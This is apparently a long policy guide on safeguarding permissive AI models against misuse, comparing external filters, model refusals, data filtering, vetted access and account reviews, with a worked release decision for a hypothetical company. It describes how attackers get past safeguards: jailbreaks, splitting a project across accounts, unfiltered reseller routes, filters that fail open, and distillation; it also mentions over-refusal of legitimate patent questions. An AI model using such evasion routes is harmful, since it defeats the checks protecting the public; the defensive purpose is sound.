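| Account review | Harm spread over many exchanges | Stored customer data and staff time | Reviewers see only what the filter flags | Ends |
| Screening of DNA orders | Attempts to turn an answer into biological material | Extra work for suppliers | No obvious shared cause | Continues |

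### A second classifier

A second classifier is the easiest protection to add, because the service already has a place to run it, but it may add less protection than a model that refuses some requests itself. Suppose a filter misses 50 of 1,000 harmful requests, 30 because its policy doesn't cover their subject and 20 because of how they are worded (these numbers are made up). A second classifier trained on the same data might catch 16 of the 20 but would miss the same 30, leaving 34 requests. A model that refuses 60% of the 50 would leave only 20. The second classifier might still look much better than the model in a test on all 1,000 requests, where it might catch 95%.

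It also adds false alarms. If each classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless requests and their mistakes don't overlap, the service blocks 0.8%.

A second classifier helps more if its policy and examples come from different people than the first one's. Even then, both may react to the same surface wording, which Wintermute and colleagues suspect is true of the commercial filters they tested. They didn't test two filters together, so before paying for a second filter, a developer should test the pair on cases the first is known to miss.

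### Restoring refusals: the case of Grok 4.6

The developer can also train a permissive model to refuse. Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, is the most prominent recent example of a model that does most of the refusing itself. LatchBio tested it on *BioSecBench-Refusal*, and both companies published accounts on 1 September. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. No other model in LatchBio's tests scored above 50% on both measures.

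LatchBio found that nearly all the refusals came from the model, whichever harness it ran in. Grok examined the attached files as well as the request. In one task, it declined when the user's harmless explanation didn't match the file. It helped with neutralising toxins but not with redesigning them. A filter that reads only the wording of a request would be unlikely to make these distinctions, so refusals like these could compensate for one of its main weaknesses.

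The results are still modest. Grok refused about 59% of the concealed threats and left about 35% of the legitimate tasks uncompleted. If all of those uncompleted tasks were refusals, its refusal rate was 24 percentage points higher for dangerous tasks than for legitimate ones. The gap was 21 points for Llama Guard 4, the best of the open filters that LatchBio tested on part of the same benchmark. Grok seems to have had better reasons for its decisions, which may matter on new tasks, but the scores alone don't show a large advantage. The benchmark also has only 46 red-team tasks. If they were a random sample of such threats, the 95% confidence interval for Grok's refusal rate would run from about 45% to 72%.

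xAI calls the analysis independent. LatchBio ran the test and helped write the benchmark, but it also sells services to companies like xAI. On its page *Latch Biosecurity*, it offers AI developers audits, red-teaming and identity checks on their customers. Its job advertisement for a *Research Partnerships Lead* mentions work with "many frontier labs", without naming them. There is no public sign that xAI is a client. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company thanks 14 evaluation partners and LatchBio isn't among them, but that list predates LatchBio's results. An assessor who relies on the test should ask both companies whether xAI paid for it.

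No outside group appears to have repeated the test on Grok 4.6. The version matters, because LatchBio found that the one it tested did much better than earlier versions with the same name. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) offers a suitable design for a separate check. It uses 47 sets of three biology prompts, and the prompts within each set have the same framing and differ only in level of risk. A model that reacts only to framing would treat all three prompts in a set alike.

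xAI's own tests suggest that the model refuses more often when the danger is easier to see. Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the most hazardous dual-use biology questions in an internal set, up from 83.3% for Grok 4.5. xAI ran its biology tests without production safeguards unless it stated otherwise, so this figure probably reflects the model itself. These refusals matter because xAI adds input and topic filters on only some of the products and services that offer Grok 4.6.

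Refusals also have to withstand deliberate attacks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) that finding a universal jailbreak would cost an attacker $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It hasn't published a figure for Grok 4.6. In xAI's own tests with production safeguards on, Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of the jailbreaks in the company's standard set, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5, but with 3.9% of those in the public StrongREJECT set, up from 1.5%.

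Adding model refusals to a filter can also block a lot of legitimate work. If a service put Llama Guard 4 in front of Grok 4.6 and the two made their mistakes independently, about 10% of the concealed threats would get through on tasks like LatchBio's, compared with 24% for the filter alone. But the service would complete only 29% of the routine tasks. Training a model to distinguish concealed threats from routine tasks is therefore more useful than training it to refuse more often.

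A filter can hinder legitimate users just as much. On the laboratory analysis tasks in *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code answered 50.3% correctly when they excluded blocked runs and 42.3% when they counted them as failures. Grok 4.6 in xAI's own harness was almost never blocked and rarely refused, and it scored about 44% either way. A biologist could reasonably prefer the less accurate model because it attempts more of the work.

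### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can leave documents about dangerous subjects out of the training data so that the finished model has less dangerous information to output. Software scans the data, perhaps with a list of keywords and then a classifier, and removes the documents it flags.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about those threats and showed no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on as many as 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly the length of 3,000 books. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods that developers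 apply after training. By comparison, training on a few dozen examples can sometimes remove a model's refusals.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt or came from a search tool. An attacker who could have asked an ordinary model for a missing step must instead find a document that contains it and give that document to the filtered model. An external filter then has a chance to recognise the document, even if the question about it sounds harmless. For an agent that searches the web, the filter has to check the search results as well as the user's messages.

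The two safeguards can still fail together. If the document is a photograph or data file that the model can interpret but the filter can't, the user restores the missing knowledge without triggering a block. An evaluator should therefore test the filtered model both with questions alone and with relevant documents attached. Testing with questions alone would overestimate the protection.

O'Brien and colleagues' results may not hold for larger language models, which may infer more of the missing knowledge. They also may not hold for protein models, where AISI was less sure that the effects of filtering would last through fine-tuning. Filtering is also better suited to subjects that depend on specialised facts than to cybersecurity, where attackers find flaws using largely the same skills that programmers use to repair them.

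Developers also have to filter training data before training, so they can't add this protection to a finished permissive model after a bad test result. They can't restore the missing knowledge for a vetted vaccine researcher by changing a setting, either. Anthropic researchers have since worked on a method called selective gradient masking, which tries to confine dangerous knowledge to a designated part of the model during training. The developer can then set that part's parameters to zero in the public version and keep them for approved users. Developers don't appear to have used this method on a large commercial model.

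Unlearning avoids the cost of retraining a model, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that clever prompting or a small amount of further training can sometimes restore the removed knowledge.

### Limiting who gets access

Unlike the other measures, trusted access usually removes a safeguard for some users. It reduces risk only if the developer uses it to make the public service stricter. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, whose filter sends most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's earlier filters blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It widened the block because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at practical scientific work. It planned to exempt selected researchers.

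Mythos 5, the version without the cyber safeguards, went first to organisations that already had access to its predecessor through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. Anthropic adds partners in consultation with the US government and planned to let other cybersecurity organisations apply. In its launch announcement, it didn't list the checks applicants would have to pass. OpenAI introduced a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can join by verifying their identity, and businesses can request access for a whole team.

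Vetting can establish who someone is, whether they work where they claim and whether their stated purpose fits their job, but not what they will do later. The Forum points out that identity checks also discourage some legitimate users and exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. A small security firm or an independent researcher may find it harder to qualify than a large company, even if their work is just as useful.

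Vetting and filtering fail for different reasons, since a cleverly worded request doesn't help anyone pass an identity check. But vetting only protects against misuse while the approved organisations keep control of their accounts. If each organisation has a 1% chance per year of having an account stolen, and thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 33% with 40 organisations and 98% with 400. Expanding the programme therefore makes a theft more likely, even if the vetting stays equally strict.

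How much harmful help a thief can get from a stolen account depends on the model. In Anthropic's Claude Code test without added safeguards, Mythos 5 refused about 90% of malicious requests, so 100 such requests might produce ten harmful answers. A model that refused only 10% would produce 90. The difference is smaller for dual-use requests because Mythos 5 also helps with nearly all of them, and a thief can ask for the same dual-use work as the account's owner.

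The developer can limit the damage from a stolen account by lifting only the part of the filter that blocks the customer's work. Anthropic's plan for biology researchers keeps the cyber safeguards on, so someone who steals a biologist's account would still face the cyber filter. Short-lived keys and limits on where an account can connect from would also help, especially when the model itself rarely refuses.

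### Finding misuse afterwards

An account-level review can combine weak evidence that a filter would ignore in a single exchange. Suppose a monitor marks 20% of exchanges in a weapons project and 1% of exchanges in ordinary research as slightly suspicious, but no single exchange is suspicious enough to block. If the service reviews every account with at least three marks in 30 exchanges, it will review 96% of accounts used for weapons projects and 0.3% of those used for ordinary research.

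With a million ordinary accounts, though, that 0.3% comes to about 3,300 people whose conversations the staff would read for no good reason. The review is also less effective if someone splits the project evenly across three accounts. Each account then has a 32% chance of reaching three marks, and the chance of catching at least one falls to 69%. Identity checks can help by linking accounts that belong to the same person.

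If a review only counts the classifier's flags, a universal jailbreak that makes every exchange look harmless defeats both the filter and the review. Payment details, connections between accounts or a different model that reads the whole history could provide a separate signal.

Reviewers also need records of the conversations. Anthropic keeps traffic for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. This was a change for its business customers. The records help Anthropic identify new jailbreaks and reduce false alarms. Once it learns of a new jailbreak, it can search the past month's records for other people who used it, which a filter that only checks new messages can't do.

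The drawback is that confidential material, such as a law firm's client documents or the code for an unannounced product, stays on Anthropic's systems for a month. During that time, a security breach or a court order could expose it, and Anthropic's staff can read it. Anthropic promises to use the data only for safety and not to train new models. It also logs every time a person views the data and deletes the data after 30 days "in almost all cases". These rules reduce the risk of abuse by staff, but they don't remove the risk of a breach. Customers who aren't allowed to keep data outside their own systems will have to choose another model.

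Keeping conversations longer would help with harmful projects that unfold slowly and with filter failures that go unnoticed. When Anthropic found that its biology classifiers hadn't run on contractors' chats for 11 months, it could search the whole period because it still had the messages. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it could have searched only about the last month. A developer with a permissive model has a stronger case for keeping records longer, since each undetected filter failure lets through more harmful answers, but customers would have to accept more exposure of their data. One compromise is to delete ordinary conversations after a month and keep suspicious ones longer, though the early steps of a harmful project may look ordinary.

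### When the weights are public

Most of these measures depend on the developer running the service. As the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point explains, the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who is using it for what. The developer can't recall an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it, and that person can run it without a filter, an identity check or any record of their questions.

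People also share altered versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed. The Center reports that these versions had almost no guardrails left in a pilot of the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark. The original refusals still help against people who download the official version and ask it directly, but they do little against someone who looks for an altered copy.

Filtering training data is the strongest of these measures once the weights are outside the developer's control, because removing a model's refusals doesn't restore knowledge it never learned. The main weakness of data filtering is that the model can still use that knowledge if a user supplies it in documents. This weakness also becomes more serious at that point, because no external filter checks the documents.

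Outside checks work whichever model a person used. A company that makes DNA can compare an order with a database of dangerous sequences and verify the customer, so a mistake by an AI company's classifier doesn't affect the result. The Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 that the law didn't require this screening and that not every supplier did it. The databases may also lack a dangerous sequence. Screening DNA orders doesn't prevent ransomware or fraud, so a developer who wants to publish a permissive model with strong cyber capabilities can't rely on a similar check before an attack begins.

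## Deciding whether the system may be released

Someone still has to decide whether to release the system to the public after the miss rate is measured, the unfiltered routes are listed and the remaining risk is estimated. For a permissive model, the decision depends on whether one external filter can be enough. Company frameworks and laws mostly leave that question open, so whoever decides needs to know the arguments as well as the rules.

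### The case for relying on one filter

One argument for relying on a filter alone is that refusals are weak against skilled attackers. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, refusal training lowered the success rate of testers' prompts only from about 16% to 14%, while adding two classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. If attackers get past refusals anyway, a developer seems to lose little by doing without them.

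Anthropic's early plans for protecting its more dangerous models did not formally rely on refusals. In October 2024, according to a log of policy updates from Anthropic (2026), the company was preparing four layers of protection: it would vet customers who needed looser settings, screen requests and responses in real time, run a slower, more thorough check on responses afterwards, and look for new jailbreaks so it could repair the classifiers. Anthropic also trained its models to refuse, so it wasn't planning a permissive model.

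A filter is also quicker to fix than a model. Anthropic deployed a new classifier within weeks of the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5. Retraining the model would probably have taken longer and might have changed how it answered harmless questions.

The same model can also serve vetted experts, as Anthropic's does under the names Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer that trained its model to refuse all the blocked requests would need to build, test and guard a second model for those experts.

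*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, makes a broader argument for not worrying too much about misuse through a company's API. According to the post, a developer only has to make sure its model adds nothing to what criminals can get from open-weight, poorly guarded or stolen models, and companies largely know how to do this with classifiers. The post also argues that if misuse became serious, everyone would notice before it was catastrophic, and companies could stop offering the models widely. It describes theft of the weights and misaligned models as much larger problems.

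### The case against it

According to the same post, some companies' safeguards seemed adequate when switched on, but the main weakness was that it was unclear whether they were on all the time. When the post appeared in the summer of 2025, Anthropic's biology classifiers had been off on its human-feedback platforms for about three months without Anthropic knowing.

That failure also shows a limit of the comparison of 16% with 14%, which used prompts from people trying hard to defeat safeguards. When a filter is off, plain requests from ordinary users reach the model, and a model like Mythos 5 still refuses most of the malicious ones. Refusals are therefore most valuable when the filter has failed for a mundane reason, such as a wrong setting, and least valuable against an expert with a jailbreak.

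Critics also point out that a filter gives no protection once someone else has the weights. Refusals give little more, since retraining can remove them. A developer of a permissive model should therefore have to show that the weights are secure, even if it adds refusals.

Someone can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes how someone can train a second model on the first model's outputs. The second model may gain dangerous skills, even from answers about ordinary programming, but it won't have the original's safeguards. The written reasoning behind an answer is especially useful for this training. In an automated test, OpenAI's attackers recovered that reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. A misuse filter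 doesn't address this kind of copying, because the copied answers may all be harmless. Refusal training doesn't either, so the developer needs separate protection.

The strongest practical objection may be the pressure to loosen a filter that annoys paying customers. A columnist for the law firm Steptoe complained that Fable 5 rejected bland questions about patents because the patents covered pharmaceutical products, and found it even more restrictive after its return in July. Such complaints are often justified, but people protected by a stricter filter, such as those who would have been harmed in an attack it prevented, don't write in because they don't know they benefited. A filter that is easy to repair is also easy to weaken, and one employee may be able to change a threshold in an afternoon.

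Mythos 5 refuses some requests but still helps security professionals with nearly all their dual-use work, so the argument about vetted experts is weaker than it looks. A developer can train a model to refuse a narrow set of plainly criminal requests and leave the disputed ones to the filter. Legitimate customers would lose little.

Relying on a single filter is easiest to justify when an attacker would need the model's help for weeks, the developer can detect a failure within a day or so, and the weights are well protected. It is very hard to justify when one answer could enable a mass killing, because any repair would come too late.

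### What the companies' own frameworks require

Several large developers publish frameworks that describe when they will release a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. xAI (2025) last updated its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 30 December 2025. The comparison below uses the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

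| Framework | Does it require several layers? | Does it require a tested result? | Could a filter alone satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own plan combines classifiers with other measures, but refusals aren't on the list | A "strong argument", with no number | Possibly |
| OpenAI | No fixed number | Internal reviewers must find that the safeguards reduce the risk enough | Possibly |
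| Google DeepMind | No fixed number | Managers must approve a safety case | Possibly |
| xAI | Yes | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in biology and chemistry | Not as written, though it could pass the test |

Anthropic's policy used to be firmer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3, which replaced it in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally."

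For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends "restrictions on model behavior, and/or measures for quickly detecting and acting on" violations of its usage policy. Under this wording, a developer may rely on detection alone, but must then make a strong case that attackers would struggle to get past the safeguards reliably and for long. Anthropic's own plan for these models includes classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming, bug bounties and security controls. A permissive model behind an equally strong filter could fit that plan.

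Anthropic commits most firmly to disclosure. Every three to six months, it will publish a risk report that gives its view of the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The policy requires an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covering a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research leaves out important information.

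An assessor also has to check which version applies. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and the August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changed thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 is specifically about cyberattacks, so an assessor of a cyber product has to look for commitments elsewhere, such as in the system card.

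OpenAI's 2025 framework forbids the release of a model with "High" capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, the safeguards must also be adequate during development. The framework treats monitoring as a possible safeguard for a model that doesn't refuse, so a filter alone could in principle be enough. An internal safety group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether to release the model.

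OpenAI judged in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes three principles behind the changes: monitor models for dangerous behaviour, train them to behave well, and limit what they can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, calls the combination "defense in depth". A permissive model behind one filter would be hard to reconcile with that approach, even if the framework's 2025 text allows it.

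OpenAI is also moving towards safety cases, but for a decision made before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and hasn't finished the framework for them. A developer could meet the training requirement and still have no good evidence about the public-facing filter.

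Google DeepMind's 2025 framework comes closest to requiring a safety case before release. Managers must approve a safety case for each dangerous capability the model has reached, and the developer may choose among refusal training, monitoring, account checks and other safeguards. Outsiders will find it hard to judge these safety cases. AI Lab Watch complained that DeepMind's report on one 2025 model contained almost no information about its safeguards. DeepMind also warned that its use of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols."

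xAI's framework is the only one of the four that makes refusal the starting point: "Our most basic safeguard against malicious use is to train and instruct" public models to decline requests that show clear criminal intent and risk severe harm. The framework also promises "redundant layers of safeguards", including input and output filters. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on refusals when it wrote the framework, because outside tests had found its models less skilled than human professionals. A permissive xAI model with strong cyber skills would break with the policy as written.

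But the framework's numerical test wouldn't reveal that a model rarely refuses. Before xAI deploys a system, it requires an answer rate below 5% on restricted biology and chemistry questions. A system whose filter blocked 96% of those questions would pass, even if the underlying model refused none of them. The test also doesn't specify any jailbreaks. SecureBio used a different set of questions, and Grok 4.20 answered well over 5% of them.

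### What the law requires in December 2026

Since August 2025, the European Union has legally required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety and security chapter allows signatories to go ahead with a model only after they judge its risks acceptable, and it requires safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks. The chapter lists refusal training and the filtering of inputs and outputs as separate examples of safeguards but doesn't require both, so a filter alone could be enough if the developer can show that it works.

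Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could also ask for a comparison of the model with the filter off and on, which outsiders usually can't get.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law sets no maximum miss rate for filters and doesn't require several layers of safeguards.

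SB 53 can give a company's own words legal force, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. xAI states that its framework complies with SB 53. Under the law, a promise of "redundant layers" is legally binding, and each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. This also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, and thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the framework contains nothing binding on models used inside the company. An assessor should find out which document is legally binding.

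SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition, as reproduced in xAI's framework, starts with a single incident that could "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It includes giving a person expert-level help with weapons, but for cyberattacks it covers what a model does "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a filter misses a request for ransomware and a criminal then uses the program, the harm may fall outside the definition, however large it is.

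New York's RAISE Act, which also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers in the United States should also ask a lawyer to confirm their duties under Illinois' SB 315 and the federal executive order of 2 June 2026. The state rules may not last, since Anthropic has shared with Congress a draft federal bill that thezvi says would override much of state law.

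The US government has influenced releases without a public standard for filters, so developers can't prepare evidence that theirs are good enough. Steptoe reports that when Fable 5 returned, Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. The list wasn't public, and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI objected to this becoming the normal process.

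Under the voluntary White House Accord, OpenAI also promised independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the first assignments, which went to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They cover whether models might secretly work against their developers, how well OpenAI monitors a large training run, and how it tests alignment. None of them tests the filter that stops members of the public from getting harmful help, so customers who hear that outsiders have assessed OpenAI should check what the assessments covered.

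Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system depends on its safeguards and on how the developer tests them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that he proposes requiring tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders and letting regulators block a release if the risk is unacceptable. This would fill the largest gap in the American rules, but Congress would have to pass it, and someone would still have to decide what miss rate is unacceptable.

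### When the maker and the filter's operator are different companies

With an open-weight model, one company may train the model, another may host it, a third may supply the filter, and a fourth may build the product. Each can reasonably assume that someone else has checked the whole system. If the model is permissive, the company that runs the filter controls the only safeguard but may know little about what the model can do.

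OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals on cybersecurity, asks governments to require model developers, hosting services, companies that offer models to customers, and users to secure the systems they control. Under this sensible division, the host is responsible for keeping the filter running, and the developer is responsible for reporting honestly how the model behaves without one. The developer remains partly responsible even if it recommends that hosts add a filter, because it knows when it publishes the weights that some won't.

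Current law doesn't divide the duties this way. SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, so a host that only runs someone else's weights has no duties under it. In the EU, the duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider that puts the model on the market. The Commission's guidelines treat another company as the provider if it changes the model substantially, for instance by retraining it with more than a third of the original computing power. Adding a filter is far too small a change to qualify. The company in charge of the only safeguard may therefore have no duties under the rules written for these models, although contract law and other general laws still apply.

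A business customer can fill some of the gap by contract:

| What the customer needs to know | Who can answer | What the contract should require |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model refuses without a filter | The maker, or the host by testing it | Results for the exact version in use |
| How much the filter misses on this model | The host | A test of the two together, repeated when either changes |
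| Whether every route has a filter | The host | A list of routes and permission to send test requests |
| Who may change the threshold | The host | Notice before any loosening |
| Who acts on a suspected crime | The host and the customer | Named contacts and a time limit |
| Who may shut the service down | The host | Authority to do so without waiting for the customer |

The maker of an open-weight model may have no contract with the host. In that case, the host has to do the tests that the maker didn't, and if it can't afford them, it shouldn't offer a dangerous permissive model to the public. A classifier vendor's benchmark can't replace these tests, because it measures how the classifier did on the vendor's requests and doesn't measure the harm this model could do when the classifier misses a request.

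### A worked decision

Suppose a company called Marlow wants to sell a permissive programming model with strong hacking skills. The model will sit behind Marlow's own filter and reach the public through a website, an API and one reseller. All the numbers in this example are made up.

The assessor starts by setting a limit before looking at the test results, so that the results can't influence it. Marlow's board and the assessor agree that the system may add at most $2 million a year in expected losses to the public. They estimate that criminals will make 5,000 serious attempts a year. Each attempt that gets help raises the chance of a successful attack by half a percentage point, and a successful attack costs $4 million on average. Each helped attempt therefore adds $20,000 in expected losses:

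0.005 × $4,000,000 = $20,000

The limit allows the model to help with 100 attempts a year, or 2% of the 5,000. Because the model rarely refuses, the assessor assumes it never does, so the filter's miss rate across all routes has to stay below 2%.

Marlow then supplies its evidence:

| Evidence | Result | Assessor's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 harmful requests with the filter off | The model helps with 1,800 | The filter stands alone |
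| The same requests with the filter on | The filter misses 24 (1.2%) | Acceptable overall |
| Results for each of eight topics | 18 of the 24 misses concern industrial control systems | Not acceptable |
| List of routes | The reseller, with 3% of traffic, runs no filter | Not acceptable |
| 400 hours of attacks by an outside team | No universal jailbreak, but the team found only one of two weaknesses that Marlow had planted | Weak evidence |
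| Trial with the classifier switched off | The service kept answering | Not acceptable |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall miss rate runs from 0.8% to 1.8%, so even the upper end is below the limit. But if harmful requests are spread evenly across the traffic, the reseller's unfiltered 3% changes the result completely:

0.97 × 1.2% + 0.03 × 100% ≈ 4.2%

This would mean about 208 attempts helped by the model and $4.2 million in expected losses, more than twice the limit. The average also doesn't show the 7.2% miss rate (18 of 250) for industrial control systems, where an attack could cost far more than $4 million.

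The assessor refuses release for now and offers to approve it under these conditions:

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Routes covered | The filter runs on every route, including the reseller's, and a test request on each route confirms it |
| Maximum miss rate | Below 2% in each topic, with 95% confidence, on requests Marlow hasn't seen |
| Failure of the classifier | The service blocks requests until the classifier works again |
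| Response time | Marlow restores the filter or shuts the service down within 24 hours of a failure |
| Outside testing | A new team gets more time and access, and must find the planted weaknesses |
| Changes | Marlow repeats the tests before it loosens the threshold or updates the model |
| Expiry | Approval ends after six months |

The miss-rate condition needs a pass mark. With 250 new requests on a topic, Marlow passes if it misses at most one. A filter with a true miss rate of 2% would pass about 4% of the time, so passing is reasonably strong evidence that the true rate is below 2%. But a filter with a true miss rate of 0.5% would fail about a third of the time by chance. With 1,000 requests, Marlow may miss up to 12, and the 0.5% filter would almost always pass, so the company has a good reason to pay for the larger test.

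The limit of 100 helped attempts a year also determines how quickly a filter failure must be dealt with. With a miss rate of 1.2% on every route, ordinary misses use up 60 of the 100, leaving 40 for periods when the filter isn't working. At 5,000 attempts a year, or nearly 14 a day, a complete failure would use up those 40 in about three days. Requiring a response within 24 hours leaves room for two or three complete failures a year, or fewer if criminals hear about one and rush to use it. If the model refused 80% of attempts, using up the 40 would take two weeks. If the whole filter failed unnoticed for 11 months, it would allow almost 4,600 helped attempts and add about $92 million in expected losses.

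Twenty-four hours is demanding but realistic. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI designed its newer monitoring for agents to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. A similar system would leave Marlow most of a day to act.

Marlow may want to use its own automated attackers instead of a new outside team. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives some support for this. In October 2026, the company reported that, for its biological weapons classifiers, it had met its goal of an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. But Anthropic chose the comparison and judged the result itself. Marlow could run its own tests every night between outside tests, but the assessor still wants testers who gain nothing if the system passes.

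The estimates behind the limit are also uncertain. If each attempt the model helps costs the public $40,000 instead of $20,000, the maximum miss rate falls to 1%, and the filter's 1.2% is too high. Marlow could then improve the filter or restrict the launch to customers with verified identities. If verification halves the number of attempts, the maximum returns to 2%. The assessor should run the calculation with several plausible costs and be suspicious of an approval that holds for only one of them.

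Some findings would lead the assessor to refuse release. If the reseller won't run the filter, Marlow has to drop the reseller. If the outside team finds a universal jailbreak that Marlow can't repair, the model must refuse harmful requests itself or be limited to a much smaller group of users. Marlow can't keep the approval if it publishes the weights, because nobody could enforce the conditions afterwards. The approval wouldn't cover a version with strong biology skills, because one dangerous answer missed by the filter might do more harm than a year of ransomware. If Marlow had declined to test the model with the filter off, the assessor would have had to refuse release at the start, because nobody would have known what the filter was blocking.

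## Running the filter after release and responding when it fails

Marlow's approval requires it to end any filter failure within 24 hours. The tests it ran before release can't show whether the filter is working on a particular afternoon. Marlow therefore needs a routine that checks every route, repeats the tests after each change and lets somebody restrict the service quickly. (The figures for Marlow are still made up.)

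### Test requests on every route

The simplest check is to send a request that the filter should always block. Marlow can train its classifier to block a harmless marker text, then send that text through the website, the API and the reseller every five minutes. If the service gives an ordinary reply, the filter isn't working on that route, and the monitoring software alerts an engineer. A harmless marker is safer than a real request for ransomware, which Marlow's model would probably answer if the filter were down.

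A customer can run a similar check from outside. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes the log of a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute as Anthropic withdrew it on 12 June 2026. The model replied just before 9:58 pm Eastern time, and the next request, a minute later, returned an error. Willison was checking whether the model was available, whereas a script that checks a filter would send the marker text and treat a normal reply as the failure.

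A single test can easily miss a partial failure. If the filter has stopped on 3% of Marlow's servers, each test has a 3% chance of reaching one of them. It takes 99 tests to have a 95% chance of finding the fault, or about eight hours at one test every five minutes.

The marker shows that the filter is connected, but the classifier could still block the marker after it stops recognising real threats. Marlow should also send 200 harmful requests a day from a closed account, with different wording each time. The test only has to record whether the filter blocked each request, so the software can delete the answers unread. At the usual miss rate of 1.2%, the filter misses two or three of the 200. An alarm set at seven misses a day would go off by chance about once every three months. If the miss rate rose to 5%, the alarm would have an 88% chance of going off on the first day and a 98% chance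 within two days.

### Missing and unusual block rates

Ordinary traffic can also reveal a filter failure. Suppose Marlow handles a million requests a day and its filter blocks about 4,000 of them, nearly all false alarms. If the whole filter stops, monitoring software can detect this within minutes, because a working filter would go five minutes without a block only about one time in a million.

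The reseller carries only 3% of the traffic and accounts for about 120 blocks a day. If the filter stops there, Marlow's daily total falls from 4,000 blocks to 3,880, which looks like an ordinary quiet day. Each route therefore needs its own alarm. The reseller averages five blocks an hour, so a two-hour gap would occur by chance in only about one in 22,000 two-hour periods. Its alarm can therefore go off after two hours without a block, but should wait longer at night, when traffic is light.

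The alarm also has to treat missing data as a failure. On Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, the wrong setting turned off both blocking and logging for 11 months, so there was no block rate to monitor. Marlow should keep a list of its routes and raise an alarm when any route stops sending data.

A sudden rise in blocks needs investigation too. Someone may be attacking the filter, or a software update may have made the classifier reject ordinary requests.

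### Why nobody complains about an outage

When a filter fails open, customers keep getting answers, and complaints may even fall because the false alarms stop.

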